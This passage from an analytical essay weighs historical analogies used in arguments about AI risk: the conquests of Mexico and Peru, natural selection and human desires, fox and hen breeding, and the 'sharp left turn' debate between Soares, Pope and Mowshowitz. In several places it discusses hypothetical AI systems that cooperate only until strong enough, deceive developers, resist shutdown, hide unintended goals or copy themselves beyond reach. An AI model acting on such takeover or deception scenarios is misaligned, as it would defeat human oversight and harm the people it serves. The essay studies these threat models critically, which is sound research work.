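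The Spaniards were not more intelligent than the people they conquered. Townsend writes that a people's technology "is not necessarily a function of their intelligence", and she takes her explanation of the technological gap from the biologist Jared Diamond. The Fertile Crescent had wild wheat and peas, which are rich in protein and worth farming full-time. The wild ancestor of maize was nearly useless as food, and Mesoamericans needed millennia of part-time cultivation to turn it into a crop that could support cities. Settled farming leads to larger populations and more inventions, so Europe and Asia had a long head start in technology.

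Strategic cunning is a form of intelligence, but the evidence that it helped the conquistadors win is shaky because much of it comes from men advertising their own brilliance. The archaeologist David Carballo makes this complaint in Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*. According to Cañizares-Esguerra's review of *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, Restall's book challenges the assumption that Cortés led the conquest at all. Cortés also made serious mistakes. According to HistoryNet, he underestimated the Aztecs, overestimated his first allies, the Totonacs, and was surprised when the Tlaxcalans fought back.

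From his own reading, Kokotajlo found it unclear whether the Aztecs had been diplomatically outclassed, and their intelligence-gathering impressed him. But he did find a difference in information between the Spanish and the Incas. Pizarro interviewed Cortés before sailing, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico and let Pizarro walk up to their emperor. Someone equally clever who had heard what happened to Moctezuma would have kept Pizarro at a distance.

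The thought experiment about the 500 local warriors doesn't establish a gap in cunning either. Besides equipment and skill, Cortés's men had a connection to a powerful country overseas. Kokotajlo acknowledges that claiming to represent such a country may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro a hearing. Local warriors with the same swords couldn't have made that claim, so they might have failed even if they had been better strategists.

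For an argument about AI, then, the reasoning has to go something like this.

1. A small force with better tools and more relevant experience can sometimes gain control of a much larger society.
2. Highly intelligent AI systems will have better tools than the people who resist them, and will have relevant experience or something just as useful.
3. So such systems could sometimes gain control of human society.

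The conquests support the first step but not the second, because they contain no example of greater intelligence producing an advantage. Kokotajlo addresses this gap in a parenthesis, where he says that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, but "perhaps an intelligence advantage would give it the same benefits as an experience advantage".

Later retellings tend to drop the "perhaps". *Precedents for the unprecedented*, an essay that collects historical parallels for the dangers of superintelligence, says Pizarro's men had "superior coordination and ruthless goal pursuit". It then draws a lesson about "a small, cognitively superior system" without explaining why superior coordination should count as superior cognition.

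The natural reply is that technology and strategy come from intelligence, so an AI that could think much better than people would presumably invent better weapons and make better plans. This may well be true. But the claim that a large enough lead in intelligence will produce tools and plans good enough to defeat people who resist is the power premise with the means of victory specified. Readers who doubt that premise will doubt the reply for the same reasons, and those who already accept it don't need the example of Cortés. Grace, for instance, thinks that technology comes mostly from the accumulated work of whole societies. The conquests fit her view fairly well, since the technological gap was wide and neither side was more intelligent. But they don't refute the reply, because a case in which intelligence didn't differ can't show how much a difference would have mattered.

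Still, the reply helps show that the conquests of Mexico and Peru support only one half of the power premise. They are evidence, independent of theories about AI, that better tools and strategy bring control, but not that greater intelligence produces better tools and strategy.

Kokotajlo also argues that if the conquerors had no advantage in cunning or experience, "the conclusion is even stronger", because they won with less. This would follow if their other advantages were also small and available to an AI. But if smallpox, a civil war or 80,000 allies explain the victories instead, the lack of an advantage in cunning makes the cases less relevant to AI.

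### Gold, land and disobedience

The conquerors destroyed other people's independence to get gold and land. This fits the instrumental convergence thesis, since wealth and territory are useful for almost anything, but the conquerors wanted riches and status for familiar human reasons. World History Encyclopedia describes the conquistadors as adventurers who shared out loot and land among themselves, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* says that they sought gold and glory. Like the farmers and loggers who cleared the apes' forest, they can't show what a system with a completely different goal would do.

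A better test would compare people whose final aims differed. The friars who followed Cortés wanted to save souls, yet Dyck notes that they built and maintained their monasteries with forced labour. *Precedents for the unprecedented* gives more examples. The Jacobins, the Bolsheviks and the Iranian revolutionaries of 1979 had very different ideals, but all tried to control the police and the press. The Jesuits, who wanted to spread Catholic doctrine, became tutors and confessors to kings.

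These examples show that people with different ideals often find power useful, but they are weak evidence for the stronger claims that Thorstad distinguished. The essay lists movements that became powerful, so it couldn't include any that never sought power. Whatever their programmes, the revolutionaries also shared a human desire for status and fear of their enemies. The Asian rulers Sharman describes had enormous resources but mostly left the sea to others. They built huge empires on land, so they weren't indifferent to resources in general, but which resources they pursued depended on what they cared about.

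The conquests provide no evidence about the proxy premise, since nobody trained the conquistadors towards a goal, but they do include a striking case of disobedience. Cortés launched his expedition without the permission of the governor of Cuba, defeated the force sent to arrest him and recruited the survivors. He and Pizarro also made agreements that they broke once they were strong enough, so Kokotajlo sees them as precedents for an AI that cooperates only until it no longer needs to. The comparison is vivid for anyone who already fears this, but Cortés's ambitions did not come from training, so his case does not help explain why an AI would have ambitions of its own, which the theoretical argument has to establish.

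### Causes that might recur

Whether the result carries over to AI depends on which cause contributed most to it. If it was divisions among the defenders, the parallel is uncomfortably good. Countries, companies and political factions already compete, and some would probably accept a powerful AI's help against a rival, as the Tlaxcalans accepted Spanish help against the Aztecs. Those that did might also expect to stay in charge afterwards.

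If disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded, the parallel is an AI that causes a pandemic to which it is immune. The Spaniards neither planned nor understood the epidemics, so the history is evidence of how much damage a new disease can do, but it provides little evidence about whether an AI would choose to release one.

The information gap is harder to apply to AI. AI systems learn from a vast record of human behaviour, including the history of these conquests, while nobody has experience of resisting a superintelligence. But people know the history of these conquests too, and forewarning can help. The Dutch warned the Japanese government before an American fleet came in 1853 to force Japan to open its ports. Japan was far behind in military technology, but it kept its independence and then modernized. The warning was probably only part of the reason, along with Japan's greater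 unity and less rapacious visitors.

Like the modern humans who kept arriving in Europe, the Spaniards had a base that their opponents couldn't reach. Even if the Aztecs had killed every Spaniard in Mexico, more would have arrived from Cuba or Spain. An AI that starts out in a data centre people can shut down would first have to acquire such a base, perhaps by copying itself to computers its opponents couldn't find or by winning a government's protection.

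## Natural selection, selective breeding and what creatures come to want

The analogies to apes, Neanderthals and conquistadors are relevant to who would win a conflict, but they provide almost no evidence about what AI systems will want. On that question, the theoretical argument relies on the proxy premise, that optimizing for one target tends to produce a system that pursues something else. The main historical evidence for this premise is the difference between what natural selection favoured and what people want.

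Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves in later generations. Biologists measure an individual's success at this by its inclusive fitness, which counts its own offspring and the extra offspring its relatives have because of its help. Hardly anyone cares about inclusive fitness. People want sweet food, sex, friends, status and children to love, and among our ancestors, those who wanted these things tended to leave more descendants. People now drink diet cola and use contraception, and few of them mind that this doesn't help them pass on their genes.

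In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why humans have any motive besides spreading their genes if selection favours nothing else. One reason is that people have understood natural selection for less than two centuries, so for nearly all of history no brain could have had the motive of spreading its genes.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues applied the observation to machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Most AI training uses gradient descent, which scores a network's outputs and slightly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, in the direction that would have improved the score. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of search process a base optimizer. The system it finds may itself search for ways to reach some goal, in which case they call that system a mesa-optimizer. In their comparison, natural selection is the base optimizer and the human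 brain is a mesa-optimizer with its own goals.

The score depends only on what the system does, so a system with an unintended goal can score as well as one with the intended goal if both goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training. The unintended goal may even score better because it is easier to act on. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a baby that cares only about how common its genes will be in the future. When it stubs its toe, it has to work out how toe injuries affect the number of its descendants, while a baby that dislikes pain just pulls its foot away.

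The best-known version is chapter 4 of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), "You Don't Get What You Train For". As AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) retells it, prehistoric people who sought out energy-rich food survived more often, but selection gave them a taste for sugar, not a desire for energy. Once people had more control over their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. Developers likewise can't directly give an AI a wish to help people, so they reward outward signs of helpfulness, such as users' approval. An AI with more power than it had in training might discover that drugging people gets more approval. Or it might have some stranger preference, best satisfied by something as different from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

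Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that such preferences are unpredictable. Robin Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* paraphrases them as saying that even if you know how selection or training produced a mind, you can predict little about what it will want in other circumstances. Ice cream and the peacock's tail, for example, would have been very hard to foresee.

Written out, the argument runs roughly as follows.

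1. Natural selection favoured genes that spread.
2. It produced creatures that want things that used to go along with spreading their genes, and not the spreading itself.
3. When humans gained new options, what they wanted and what selection had favoured came apart.
4. Training shapes the goals of AI systems in much the same way.
5. So AI systems will want things that went along with high scores in training, and these will come apart from what developers intended once the systems have new options.

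Steps 1 to 3 are about something that has already happened. Step 4 is the transfer premise, and step 5 is a prediction.

Evidence for the observation in step 2 also comes from other animals. In 1983 the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, whose shiny brown glass resembles the females' wing cases. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards street lamps because the brightest horizon used to be the one over the sea. These examples make it very plausible that natural selection tends to produce proxies. But because they all come from natural selection, they provide little evidence about whether other processes do the same.

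### Did selection have a target?

Kaj Sotala, in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, objects that the argument misdescribes selection. In his view, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not the goal of selection.

He imagines breeding moths for a lighter colour. He starts with 100 moths, which have 120 light copies of a colour gene and 80 dark copies. He lets all 36 moths with two light copies breed, along with 36 of the 48 with one of each and 8 of the 16 with two dark copies. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the next generation gets 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones. The light version's fitness is 5,400/120 = 45, and the dark version's is 2,600/80 = 32.5. The breeder was optimizing for lightness, and the difference between the two fitness values reflects how much he favoured it, so it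 would be odd to say that he was optimizing for fitness.

Sotala thinks selection in the wild is similar, except that the favoured trait keeps changing. Soot from factories made dark moths harder for birds to see, and cleaner air later reversed the advantage. Birch reports in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that most population geneticists don't think selection maximizes fitness in general, although ecologists often assume it does. When a trait's advantage depends on how many others have it, selection can lower average fitness. In a textbook example that Sotala borrows, some fruit bushes evolve trunks and shade out their neighbours. Once every plant has a trunk, they shade one another and all bear less fruit.

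If selection favoured particular traits, we should compare those traits with what people want now, and Sotala finds little change. Selection favoured people who cared about their children, and most people still do. He cites a 2022 study in which 22 per cent of respondents neither had nor wanted children. He also denies that contraception broke a reliable link between sex and surviving children. Foragers have long limited their families by infanticide or neglect, and among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Desire for sex alone was therefore never enough, and the wish to raise children has always competed with other wishes. Sotala infers that an AI trained steadily for one thing might stick to it better than humans have stuck to anything.

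A commenter called leogao accepted most of these facts but denied that they help. Birds, unlike the breeder, have no preference about colour. Dark moths did well in sooty cities because they survived, so what selection favoured throughout is closer to survival and reproduction than to any colour. The argument also doesn't require humans to have acquired new drives, because the old drives persist but have different effects in a new environment.

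Leogao later gave a good example of how different those effects can be. For almost all of history, nobody could do anything towards eradicating a disease. Then, within a few generations, people invented vaccines, set up international organizations and wiped out smallpox. Curiosity, fear of death and concern for others, which are all ancient motives, led to this unprecedented behaviour without people evolving a new desire to eradicate diseases.

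In reply, Sotala distinguishes two versions of the argument. He accepts the weak version, in which a drive keeps operating after circumstances change, regardless of its original function, so we shouldn't assume that an AI's behaviour will still serve its developers' purpose in new circumstances. In the strong version, human behaviour has also departed unrecognizably from what selection favoured, and AI behaviour probably will too. He rejects this version, and the facts about children support him.

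Part of the disagreement is about how to describe what selection favoured. Selection mostly succeeded if the target was caring for children, but mostly failed if it was spreading genes. Nothing in biology makes either description the right one, because selection has no intentions. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares grants that evolution can't want anything but thinks this makes the situation no better. He is right that it doesn't make people any more devoted to their genes, but it does make it hard to say how far human goals depart from what selection favoured. AI developers do have intentions, so there is a fact about how far a system's goals depart from them, but the human case can't be used to estimate it.

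The sucralose example has a similar weakness. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that obesity from too much sugar harms health and fertility, so a sweetener without calories may bring people closer to what selection favoured. The example still shows how hard it is to predict what people will invent to satisfy a desire. Contraception is a better example of how people can satisfy an evolved desire without reproducing.

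### Eight billion humans

Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that the human case is a success. He estimates that there are more than 10,000 times as many copies of human genes as of the average great ape species' genes. This is about right as a headcount, since there are eight billion people and a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. He adds that if intelligence tended to turn creatures against reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier species that became intelligent and stopped having children, but nobody has found any.

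One commenter replied that Cannell had chosen the wrong measure, because selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. Suppose gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than others, but every copy of A makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the opposite. A still replaces B within the species, even if the species then dies out. By this measure humans do badly, since many could have far more children but choose not to.

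Cannell answered that the exact measure doesn't matter as long as humans aren't a failure by it. In the AI disaster people fear, the developers' goals would score zero, and nothing like that has happened to human genes. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks proxies always lead to ruin. But he doesn't deny that humans have proxies. He thinks a mixture of many drives worked better than a single conscious desire for fitness would have, and that some people's wish to continue a bloodline is a further safeguard.

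His success story also has a cause that AI may lack. Humans can't flourish as a species without copying human genes, so their prosperity required passing on those genes, whatever people wanted. Once AI systems can maintain themselves, nothing similar ties their prosperity to that of people.

It may also be too early to judge. Birth rates have been low for only a few generations, and in South Korea they have fallen below one child per woman. Another commenter expects groups that want more children to replace those that don't. Selection may correct the problem this way, but it would take many generations. AI developers could correct a system much faster, if the system didn't prevent them.

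### Is training like selection?

The observation in step 2 holds up well, and doubts about it mostly concern how far desires have diverged from what aids reproduction. Step 4 is much harder to defend.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes identified three parts of the comparison: an automated search finds an algorithm, the search does most of the design work, and the resulting algorithm is intelligent without further searching. He doubted that all three would be true of advanced AI. Engineers developed flying machines by studying birds and aerodynamics and experimenting, not by breeding machines over many generations. He expected AI developers to design a learning algorithm the same way, and the algorithm to keep learning as it worked. In that case, the developers' code corresponds to the human genome, training corresponds to a human lifetime,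 and only the developers correspond to evolution.

His forecast has been only moderately accurate. Engineers wrote the learning algorithms behind today's language models, but gradient descent produced the models' inner workings, which researchers only partly understand. The trained models can also work through long, difficult problems without any change to their weights. Two of his three parts fit these models fairly well, and the other, about who does the design work, fits at least partly.

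Byrnes never meant the criticism to be reassuring. He expected it to be very difficult to give AI the right goals on either picture. Elsewhere he has called it plausible that AI systems will care about odd correlates of their training signal, and he reaches this conclusion from how people learn during their lives, without relying on natural selection. Someone who rejects the evolutionary case on his grounds therefore has no reason yet to reject the proxy premise. (Quintin Pope's criticism of the same comparison mainly concerns sudden gains in capability.)

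The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, object to a different use of evolution. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued that competition will subject AI systems themselves to natural selection, which usually makes creatures selfish. Boudry and Friederich reply that selection can be more or less blind. They call a population domesticated when people control which of its members reproduce. Dog breeders have selected for meekness and obedience, and killed or refused to breed from dogs that attacked people. AI systems are also domesticated in this sense, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

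They warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, an army could select AI systems for lethality, and systems that copied themselves without supervision could go feral. But if they are right, the selfishness of wild animals is poor evidence about AI systems when developers decide what to keep.

This barely affects the proxy premise, because an unintended goal doesn't have to be selfish. Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that hides its motives from the people selecting it. They answer that it would have to be selfish already, so the deception can't explain how it became selfish. That answer works against Hendrycks, but not against someone who thinks that training might produce a harmless-looking but unintended goal, such as getting high ratings, since an AI could have reason to hide that goal too. This reason comes from the instrumental convergence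 thesis, which Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave aside.

### MacAskill's criticism and the answers to it

The philosopher William MacAskill, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book in 2025, thought evolution was a fine way to give laypeople the gist of how training works, but a bad guide to how difficult alignment is. He argued that evolution had no aim of producing creatures that would maximize fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas developers will be trying to do the equivalent. They can watch a system in a huge range of situations, including ones designed to bring out bad behaviour, and can look inside it, at least partially. They can also shape one mind in detail instead of choosing among random variants, and can train against a desire for power, which selection often favoured.

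Jeremy Gillen, an AI alignment researcher, replied that MacAskill had misstated the chapter. On Gillen's reading, Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution, along with examples from AI, only to show that the link between training and preferences is complicated and poorly understood. This supports the modest conclusion that alignment is not a job for fools. Their stronger conclusion, that alignment is unrealistically difficult with current methods, depends, he says, on the further claims that some complications are hard to detect and fix, and that some will appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs. A colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares also denied that they were simply inferring that humans will fail because evolution did.

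Another commenter thought Gillen was reading more precision into the book than it contains. Gillen had accused MacAskill of confusing a single training run with the whole process of training, testing and correcting a system, but the commenter doubted that the book distinguished between the two.

Whoever is right about the book, Gillen's version of the argument is better, and it relies much less on evolution. The differences MacAskill points to are all reasons to think that developers could notice or fix unwanted goals. We can't learn from evolution whether they will, because nobody was checking or trying to fix the goals of early humans. So Gillen has to rely on evidence from AI, and he cites the oddities that current language models still display after their developers have tried to remove them.

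Another reply to MacAskill is that developers would have serious difficulty testing how an AI would behave if it could take over the world, because its options would be very different from those of an AI that answers questions. To find out how someone would behave as emperor of the galaxy, you would have to make them emperor, which would be reckless, or convince them that they were, which would probably fail. Developers can still learn something from how a system uses smaller amounts of power. Human evolution is relevant in one respect, because it includes a large increase in power. For most of their history people could do little about their environment, and then they could do a great deal.

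### Breeding as the rival case

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, suggested in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that animal breeding was a better analogy for AI training than natural selection, because developers shape training deliberately. He thought that humans bred for friendliness and for accepting correction would quite likely be friendly and correctable across the range of things humans now do. If the cleverest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thought it might work until their descendants were far more capable than any human today.

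*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a LessWrong post responding to Yudkowsky and Soares, develops the idea with dogs. People controlled the environments in which wolves became dogs, much as developers choose an AI's training data and rewards. Most breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. The post argues that gradient descent should do better still, because it adjusts every weight directly while breeders have to wait for a useful mutation. Language models can also represent complicated ideas such as human welfare, which no dog's genes could encode.

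The best-documented attempt to breed animals for friendliness began in 1959 in Novosibirsk, in the Soviet Union. The geneticist Dmitri Belyaev and his colleague Lyudmila Trut started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. An experimenter tested each pup every month, from one month old until six or seven months, by offering it food by hand while trying to stroke it. Pups that fled or bit went into the lowest class, and pups that wagged their tails and whined went into the highest. The experimenters usually bred no more than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females. They didn't train the foxes and kept the animals' contact with people brief, so that any change would come from the foxes' genes.

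By the sixth generation, some pups were so eager for attention that the experimenters added a new top class, the "domesticated elite". These foxes whimpered to attract people and licked them like dogs. Trut reported in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999) that 18 per cent of pups belonged to this class in the tenth generation, 35 per cent in the twentieth and 70 to 80 per cent when she wrote. A few of the tame foxes escaped for several days, but all came back.

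In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Kathryn Lord and colleagues traced the foxes' ancestors to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. They objected that the Soviet experiment had therefore not started with wild animals. Old photographs from the island show foxes that were already friendly, and some had the white patches that later writers took for a by-product of the experiment. Trut had acknowledged in 1999 that the founders were tamer than wild foxes, but many retellings left this out.

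The objection doesn't undermine the main result. The institute also bred a separate line for aggression, and those foxes became more hostile, so the selection clearly affected behaviour. But Belyaev and Trut may largely have been concentrating friendliness that was already present in the foxes, which is easier than creating it. This could be good news for AI, because developers also have some kindness to build on. Before anyone trains a language model to be helpful, it has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains plenty of kindness as well as plenty of unkindness.

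### What breeders can see

The fox experiment doesn't refute the proxy premise. The experimenters selected foxes by how they reacted to a person's hand, and got foxes that love attention. A fox would have passed this test whether it cared about people's welfare or merely enjoyed being stroked. The LessWrong post raises this problem too, suggesting that superintelligent dogs might build a world full of happy dogs and ideal owners, and replace humans with something that played with them more.

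Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin on the underlying limitation: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Poultry breeders ran into it when they selected hens for individual egg production and also got aggressive hens, which injured and killed one another in shared cages. In an experiment published in 1996, the geneticist William Muir selected whole cages of related hens by how well the group did. Annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to about 9 per cent in the third.

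Both sides can cite the hens as evidence. Selecting for a measurable target produced something nobody wanted, as the proxy premise predicts. Selecting for a better target then fixed the problem quickly, as Christiano would hope. But the breeders could easily see the problem because hens were dying, while an unwanted goal in an AI might have no visible effect until the AI had the chance to act on it.

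One of Yudkowsky and Soares's colleagues made a similar point with tigers. A tiger's orange coat is conspicuous to us, but the deer it hunts can't easily tell orange from green, so natural selection didn't eliminate orange coats. Developers might likewise miss some aspect of an AI because their tests don't measure it. He added that pugs have trouble breathing although nobody bred them for that. Breeders, he said, at least start with an animal whose basic nature they know.

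Another forum writer, who agreed that the danger was serious, thought this reply left out how neural networks learn. Many possible systems would pass any given test, but gradient descent tends to find simple ones rather than random ones. If so, the important question is whether the simplest system that fits the training data has the goal its developers intended, not how many strange systems could pass.

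### Choosing between the two cases

Human evolution and animal breeding seem to support opposite conclusions, so anyone who wants to learn from them has to decide which is more like AI training. The table compares them on points central to the disputes above.

| | Human evolution | Tame foxes | AI training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the target | Nobody | Breeders | Developers |
| What determined success | Surviving and reproducing | A pup's reaction to a person | Scores for individual outputs |
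| What feedback changed | Which genes became common | Which foxes bred | The system's weights, directly |
| Did the learner become more powerful than whoever chose the target? | Nobody chose it | No | Perhaps, in future |
| Resulting desires | Many correlates of reproduction | Human attention | In dispute |

Training resembles breeding in that someone chooses the target. But no breeder has ever produced an animal that could overpower humanity, so the foxes are no evidence about what happens when a learner gains that much power. Humans gained a huge amount of power as they evolved, but no one was trying to keep their desires on target. Neither case has both a deliberate trainer and a learner that becomes more powerful than its trainer, which is the combination people worry about.

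Some similarities matter much more than others, so counting them won't help. To know which ones matter most, we need to explain why selection produced proxies, and the possible explanations apply to AI to different degrees.

If animals evolved to want proxies for inclusive fitness because no early brain could represent fitness itself, the analogy is weak, since language models can already explain what their developers want. The analogy is better if the reason was that proxies are easier to act on, because a model may also find it easier to predict what a user will like than what will be good for the user, and the two usually earn similar scores in training. The explanation that applies best to AI is that selection acted on behaviour and not on motives. Training mostly works the same way, though developers who can partly read a model's internal states have some chance of taking its motives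 into account.

These are claims about how training shapes goals, and someone who knew which of them were true could apply them to AI without using the examples of condoms or foxes. This is the non-redundancy problem that Davies and Russell described. Without that knowledge, a reader has no principled way to choose between the cases and will probably choose the one that fits what they already believe about training.

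### What human desires are still evidence for

The evolutionary case nevertheless has an advantage over the extinction of the Neanderthals, where people often infer the crucial fact from the conclusion they want to support. Biologists can establish that animals pursue proxies without assuming anything about AI or about optimization in general. The case therefore supports the proxy premise, at least for one powerful optimizer. Readers who thought that optimizing hard for a target would reliably produce a creature that wants it should be less confident of that.

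The example of evolution should change readers' minds less if they already accept the reasoning about behaviour and scores, because they would have expected something like it. Readers who met evolution as a motivating example for that reasoning, as in Ngo's list, have already taken it into account. Direct tests on trained systems are also now better evidence than a single biological process.

Human desires also provide less-discussed evidence that a mind can understand the process that produced it and still keep its own goals. After Darwin, people learned what had shaped their desires, and almost nobody responded by trying to have as many descendants as possible. This strengthens the reply to Thorstad's example of GPT-4o, which recognized a monstrous plan to cure cancer. But selection never rewarded anyone for doing something because selection favoured it. Developers do reward AI systems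 for following their intentions, so the human case may exaggerate how indifferent a trained system would be to those intentions.

To reach step 5, the argument has to assume that whatever caused evolution to produce proxies also occurs in training, and that developers won't find and correct the results in time. Even if both assumptions are true, it doesn't follow that the proxies are dangerous. For example, humans feel affection for children, strangers and sometimes animals such as gorillas, and none of these feelings is a desire to spread genes. The history of human desires also includes no contest between intelligent creatures and the process that made them, so it isn't evidence for the power premise.

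## The rapid growth of human capability

The argument from human desires mostly leaves out how fast people gained the power to act on those desires, which Nate Soares made central in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He argued that human abilities grew far faster than natural selection could adjust human motives, and that AI abilities may likewise outgrow the good behavior that developers trained into a system. He called this moment a "sharp left turn".

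People still want food and sex for their own sake, even now that they know about genes. Human abilities, however, worked well in situations that natural selection had never prepared anyone for. For example, people reached the Moon even though their ancestors were never selected for skill at rocket engineering.

Soares imagines a company called OpenMind, whose AI learns to pursue goals that its developers describe in English. It lets certain characters remove it from video games, and it answers moral questions correctly. The developers conclude that alignment is easy. Then the AI's abilities extend far beyond its training, and it starts resisting shutdown and deceiving the developers when that is useful.

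Soares thinks this is likely because many tasks reward the same habits of accurate thinking, so a system that learns them in some fields can use them in others. No similarly strong force pulls its goals towards what the developers want. Once it can plan well, it will see that shutdown would interfere with almost any goal, as the instrumental convergence thesis implies.

The argument from human history runs roughly as follows.

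1. Natural selection gave early humans motives that led them to spread their genes fairly well.
2. Human abilities then grew far faster than selection could change those motives.
3. As a result, people often use their abilities in ways that don't spread their genes.
4. The general abilities of AI systems will also grow very quickly at some point.
5. So the good behaviour that developers had seen before that point will probably not last.

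Step 4 contains the transfer premise, and Soares offered human history as evidence for it. When some people told him that no single AI would get far ahead of the rest, he answered that in "the one real example of intelligence being developed", the new species had sharply outperformed all the others. But his theory about habits of thinking doesn't depend on that example. *Sharp Left Turn*, an essay defending him, says that readers overlook the theory and mistake his idea for a simple observation that abilities generalize better than alignment.

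Soares also mentioned a rival explanation, that humans succeeded simply because they invented culture, but he chose not to argue about it.

### A loss that culture removed

The AI researcher Quintin Pope developed the cultural explanation in detail in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Most animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that learning disappears when they die. The next generation inherits slightly different genes and starts again. A species can therefore build up useful information only as fast as its genes change, however quickly each animal learns.

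Humans got around this by passing on part of what they learned. To estimate the effect, Pope assumes that a brain makes two small changes to itself every second. Over a 20-year generation, that comes to about 1.2 billion changes, while selection takes one step. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches later generations, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. The estimate treats one change in a brain as equal to one step of selection, which Pope thinks probably underestimates the brain.

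On this account, human brains had been learning quickly all along and didn't suddenly become much better at it. Human capability grew enormously because culture began to preserve what people learned, most of which had previously been lost.

AI developers don't waste learning on that scale. As Pope points out, the best way we know to get a capable system from a given amount of computing power is to train one large model, and developers keep the resulting weights. The equivalent of evolution would be to train millions of tiny models, delete each one, slightly change the learning algorithm and start again. Developers do usually train each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computing power than the one before. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, perfectly reusing all the earlier training would add only about 11 per cent to the newest run.

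To repeat the human case by the same mechanism, Pope argues, a developer would have to do all of the following:

- deliberately create a learner inside the training process, with a reward signal of its own that makes no mention of human values;
- give this learner roughly billions of times as much optimizing power as the process that is supposed to shape it;
- let it run without supervision, limits or intervention.

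The learner corresponds to the human brain, whose reward system includes no measure of genetic fitness. Evolution does not correct someone who is learning the wrong things. Pope thinks no sane developer would copy this arrangement, since it would be a terrible way to build a capable system, let alone a safe one. One research method did use 10 to 40 times as much computing power in its inner learning loop as in its outer one, but later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop.

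He illustrates the point with a car maker called EVO-Inc. Engineers elsewhere want to build more powerful cars, and someone warns that these may explode, because EVO-Inc.'s cars sometimes did. But the insane space clowns who run EVO-Inc. turn out to have fitted its cars with armed landmines instead of hubcaps, so other makers can learn almost nothing from the explosions. Their own fuel tanks may still catch fire in a crash, but EVO-Inc.'s crash data would only mislead them. They might put armour between the driver and the wheels, which would not prevent a fuel tank fire.

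Pope concludes that if we understand the mechanism behind the human jump in ability, and it doesn't apply to AI, we have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI progress, even as an illustration.

Pope also rejects the part of the analogy about motives. Soares fears an AI that learns in one environment and then behaves differently in another. Pope sees ancient and modern humans as the products of separate training runs, because modern people learned from modern surroundings rather than growing up on the ancient savannah and then moving to a city. This argument is only partly convincing, because some of what shaped ancient people also shapes us. For example, a child in a city inherits the taste for sugar that served foragers well.

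### Mowshowitz's response and Pope's answer

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied that explaining one development in human history doesn't make evolution irrelevant. He thought Pope's standard would also rule out most arguments that use a group of past cases, or reference class, to predict a new one, because someone can nearly always point to a cause that doesn't apply directly to the new case.

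He found Pope's conditions far too strict as well. In his view, an AI could escape its developers' control if it was better than the training process at whatever mattered, without being billions of times more powerful, and it wouldn't matter whether anyone had created it deliberately. He even thought that if a company like EVO-Inc. can fit landmines to its cars and still dominate the market, people should be less willing to trust companies to avoid obvious dangers.

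Pope had granted that AI might progress very fast in other ways, such as by contributing to AI research or finding new training data for itself. Mowshowitz thought both looked very much like culture, because people also work out how to teach each other and prepare special material for their children to learn from.

Pope answered that his conditions described only a repeat of the human case by the same mechanism, not every way an AI could become misaligned. He accepted that evolution and AI development share some causes, but said these play different roles. For example, more optimization produces more progress in both, but this implies that existing trends will continue in AI, while it implies an enormous jump in human evolution because culture suddenly put a vast amount of wasted learning to use.

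He therefore recommended building a causal model of each process, using human history to revise our beliefs about the causes the processes share, and then working out what follows for AI. When he tried this, he reached only trivial conclusions. He rated the resemblance to culture as low for AI systems doing research and moderate for AI systems finding data, but he thought resemblance was the wrong thing to measure.

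Mowshowitz had also asked readers to imagine a history in which civilization took millions of years of steady progress and people consciously tried to spread their genes. Such a history would surely have made us less worried about AI, so the actual one should make us more worried. This reasoning is correct, but how much more worried we should be depends on how likely the actual history was on each view. If a species with human brains and human culture was nearly certain to take off, whether or not intelligent systems generally tend to, then its takeoff is almost no evidence of a general tendency. Pope held this view, and he considered the slow history close to impossible.

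By the end of the exchange, the two disagreed less. Mowshowitz accepted that he had read Pope's claim too broadly. He also agreed that if the known causes made the human jump inevitable, people should discuss those causes instead of citing the jump. But he didn't think the causes made the jump quite inevitable, and he pointed out that most people wouldn't find them obvious without the example.

### When a known cause makes a case redundant

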